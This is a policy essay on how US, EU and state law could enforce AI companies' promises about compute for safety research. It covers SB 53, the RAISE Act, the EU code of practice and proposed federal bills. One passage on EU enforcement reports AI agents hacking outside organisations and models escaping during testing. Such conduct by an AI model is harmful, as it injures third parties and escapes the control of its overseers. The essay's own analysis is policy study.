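A company that says it devotes 10 percent of its research compute to safety when it devotes 4 percent has made a false statement. If it says it *will* devote 10 percent, the statement is false when made only if the company doesn't intend to do it. A company that meant it but changed its mind a year later has broken its promise but hasn't lied. Courts generally won't infer a lie from a broken promise alone, so a plaintiff would need better evidence, such as an internal budget from the week of the promise that left out the 10 percent.

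A company can also turn an old promise into a claim about the present by repeating it. OpenAI did this in July 2024, when it told senators that it continued to uphold its 20 percent commitment. Anyone trying to prove that statement false would first have to establish what the 20 percent meant, and the wording makes that very hard.

Regular compute reports would be designed to make companies state what they are currently doing. Larsen and Dean recommend that companies state in these reports that they aren't using undisclosed outside compute or misclassifying capability research. They would first put the reports in the safety framework that California requires, then move them to financial disclosures or a regulation with stronger penalties.

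### Blog posts, filings, charters and contracts

The FTC has often treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. The process can take years. Facebook accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. A promise about safety compute would be a harder case, because the FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to affect customers' decisions. Some businesses may choose an AI supplier for its safety record, but few are likely to ask how much of its research compute goes to safety.

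Investors bringing an ordinary fraud suit must generally prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money when the truth came out. A company that moved safety compute to a profitable product may have raised its share price, leaving investors with no loss to claim. The SEC can sue without proving such a loss, but neither kind of case would normally restore the safety team's compute.

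The rules are stricter for the document a company files before first selling shares to the public. Investors who buy those shares can sue over a false statement without proving intent. These first sales are also not covered by a US law that protects companies' forecasts when they come with adequate warnings. The 10 percent promise would therefore carry more legal risk in a filing like Anthropic's Form S-1 than in a later annual report.

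A clause in a company's charter, its founding legal document, binds the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose shareholders can sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public interest. In a listed company, those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Judges give directors wide discretion in balancing profit and the public interest, but a charter clause reserving 10 percent of resources for safety would leave much less room for argument.

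The company could still amend the charter. That generally takes the board's approval and a majority of shareholder votes, and Anthropic's founders will hold that majority. Anthropic could make the clause harder to remove by requiring the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

A contract gives an outsider a direct right to sue, but the outsider may have trouble proving a loss. If a company promises a university that it will spend 10 percent of its research compute on its own safety work, the university loses nothing measurable when the company spends only 4 percent. The contract could set in advance what the company owes for each missing chip-hour. US courts will enforce such a payment if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a punishment. To keep the company from simply paying to break its promise, the payment might have to be several times the chips' rental price. A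 court might reject a payment that large unless the contract explained why scarce chips were worth that much.

### California's SB 53

In California, a company breaks the law if it fails to keep a promise about safety resources that it put in its safety framework. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. This duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. If the framework promises 10 percent of the company's resources to safety and the company delivers 4 percent, the attorney general can enforce the promise without proving that anyone lied.

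But the law doesn't require the company to make the promise. It lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessments and internal governance, and budgets and compute are not among them. A cautious lawyer would probably advise a company to leave out any number, because a specific figure creates a liability and a statement of "strong commitment" to safety creates almost none.

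A company can also withdraw the promise. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, but the embarrassment of publicly explaining a cut to safety compute might prevent some cuts.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. California could therefore penalize a developer for a blog post that falsely claims a 10 percent share for safety work, if that work concerns catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest counting error would probably be exempt, and a sincere promise that the company later abandoned might be too.

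The attorney general still has to learn about the shortfall. Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations of the law, and the company must not retaliate against them. They are better protected than OpenAI's departing staff were in 2024, but the protection may not cover a researcher who studies future models and has no responsibility for incidents. A company can redact trade secrets, possibly including compute figures, from its published documents. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the originals for five years, so the evidence should survive.

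The penalty is small for companies of this size. If a company spent $5.6 billion a quarter on compute, as Anthropic recently did, and used 60 percent of it for research, a promise to devote 10 percent of research compute to safety would be worth $336 million a quarter. Delivering only 6 percent would free $134 million of compute for other work, and the maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is less than 1 percent of that. The law doesn't specify whether a shortfall that lasts a quarter is one violation or many. Even if a court counted each of 92 days separately, the penalties would total $92 million, which is still less than the value of the freed compute.

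An earlier version of the bill had a higher maximum penalty, $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

### New York's RAISE Act

Only the state can enforce New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, so a safety researcher or a customer can't sue under it. A company that doesn't comply with its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A March 2026 amendment cut these maximums to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also brought the act closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes the same revenue threshold as California's and largely the same contents for the safety framework.

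A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can require further reports or publications that promote safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to make companies publish the share of their compute that goes to safety. Outsiders could then track that share, but the office could not use this power to require spending on safety.

### The EU's "appropriate" resources

Of the three, only the EU has rules that mention resources directly. They are in a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Measure 8.2 of the code, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits a company's management bodies to overseeing the resources given to the people who manage systemic risks, which are large-scale harms from the most advanced models. These resources include staff, money, information and compute, and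 must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models".

The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing those risks. A company could argue that giving safety either 2 or 20 percent of its compute was appropriate. The measure also covers people assigned responsibility for managing risk. A company might equip its risk department well and still leave researchers short of compute for work on models that don't exist yet.

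The code is more concrete about testing. Teams that evaluate models must have "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long tests, parallel tests, and repeats. They must also have enough time, and the code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most tests. An inspector could check whether a team shortened a test or skipped a repeat because it lacked chips, without first deciding what share of compute is right.

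Companies' own frameworks contained little about resources for safety when the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared them with the EU code. Its entries on decision-making, which it compared with Measure 8.2, described who approves a release or reviews a risk but gave no amounts of money or compute. Companies may have added more since. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model document based mainly on the code, has a heading for the allocation of appropriate resources, so a company that starts from it would at least have to write something there.

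The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the resource provisions. Meta isn't on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in another way.

### Enforcement in the EU

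The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over these companies on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models, require a company to reduce a risk, and limit a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, about nine times the value of the missing compute in the California example. But the Commission would have to show a breach of the AI Act, and missing a self-imposed 10 percent target wouldn't prove one.

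The European Commission calls technical discussions its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the case raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, the Commission may also have little power over the resources that companies devote to controlling unreleased models.

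Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked both companies how they had changed their safety practices after the incidents. Their answers could include more staff or compute. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use for itself.

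The AI Office already has some ways to learn about a shortage. Signatories must track their key decisions about managing systemic risk and show them to the office on request, and these could include a decision to cut the testing team's compute. Employees can report possible violations through a secure tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If an employee reported that a test had ended early for lack of chips, the office would know which document to request.

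### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The US government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed on deadlines in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

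| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

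None of these commitments mentions a budget or compute. A company could meet the first with three people and a few chips. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord could still help protect safety resources if a company asked its auditor to check safety's share of compute and gave the result to the board committee, but the company would be free not to.

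Three proposals in Congress would go further: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the measures Transformer describes is a minimum budget for safety, and none of the proposals has become law.

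The proposals could still affect safety resources indirectly. A company that needs approval for a release has to provide chips for the tests the regulator requires, and evaluators who work inside a company might learn when managers refuse the safety team's requests.

### For and against a legal minimum

The main argument for a legal minimum is that it would reduce the competitive disadvantage of devoting resources to safety. Suppose two rivals each use 50 units of compute for capability research and 5 for safety. If one moves 5 units from capability research to safety, it has 45 left for capability research while its rival still has 50. If a law makes both companies move 5 units, they stay level. A legal minimum would also survive a change of chief executive or board, which a company's own rules might not.

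A legal minimum removes the competitive disadvantage of devoting resources to safety only among companies that the law covers. California, New York and the EU can apply their laws to foreign companies that offer models in their territory, but not to those that don't. Companies that exceed the minimum are also still at a disadvantage. If the law required 10 units of resources for safety, a company that devoted 15 would have 5 fewer for other work than an equally resourced rival that devoted only 10.

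Any required share of budget or compute would be partly arbitrary, since nobody has measured how much a given share reduces danger. A legislature could let an agency set the share and require regular reviews. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies the law covers. But the agency could lower the share as well as raise it, and companies would lobby over it every year.

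Relabelling is a more practical problem. A company that devotes 6 percent of its research compute to safety could reach a 10 percent minimum by counting existing projects that make its models both safer and more useful, without starting any new safety work. It could also underreport its total research compute. If it reports 50 units, including 5 for safety, it appears to meet the minimum. But if it also uses 25 units for capability research on undisclosed chips, the true share is 6.7 percent. Lifland argues that companies could use hidden compute to evade almost any limit on AI research, including rules that don't mention compute, so regulators would need verified records of all of a company's chips before they could enforce a minimum.

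Those records would cost small companies proportionally more. If logging and auditing cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of a $10 billion compute budget but 5 percent of a $100 million one. Large companies also find it easier to hire enough safety researchers to use the required compute. Lawmakers could exempt smaller companies, as California and New York do by applying their framework rules only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. But under a revenue threshold, a start-up could raise billions from investors, train a dangerous model and remain exempt because it sells very little.

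### An adequate budget or a fixed number

A legislature could instead require adequate resources, as the EU code does for testing. The choice changes what a regulator has to prove. Suppose a company cuts safety's share of research compute from 6 percent to 3 percent. Under a 5 percent minimum, a regulator with reliable records can prove the violation by comparing two numbers. If the law only required adequate resources, the regulator would have to show that the cut left necessary work undone, and the company will usually know much more than the regulator about what that work required.

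Suppose the company keeps safety at 6 percent while it builds a far more dangerous model that needs twice as much safety work. It still meets the minimum, but its safety resources are no longer adequate. A duty of adequacy can also cover staff, so a company couldn't satisfy it by giving thousands of chips to a team of four.

Britain's nuclear regulator makes "adequate" enforceable by requiring each site to justify a baseline of staff and skills, and it can halt cuts. The EU code requires no such baseline for safety compute. A law on AI could require each company to set its own baseline, explain why it is enough for the risks, and keep to it until the company publishes a new justification.

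California law already provides most of what is needed to enforce a company's promise about safety resources. SB 53 requires companies to comply with their frameworks and explain material changes, so legislators would mainly need to add safety resources to the list of subjects a framework must cover. They wouldn't have to set the percentage of resources that goes to safety, but companies could then choose very low ones, and SB 53 gives no official the power to reject a framework because its promises are too weak.
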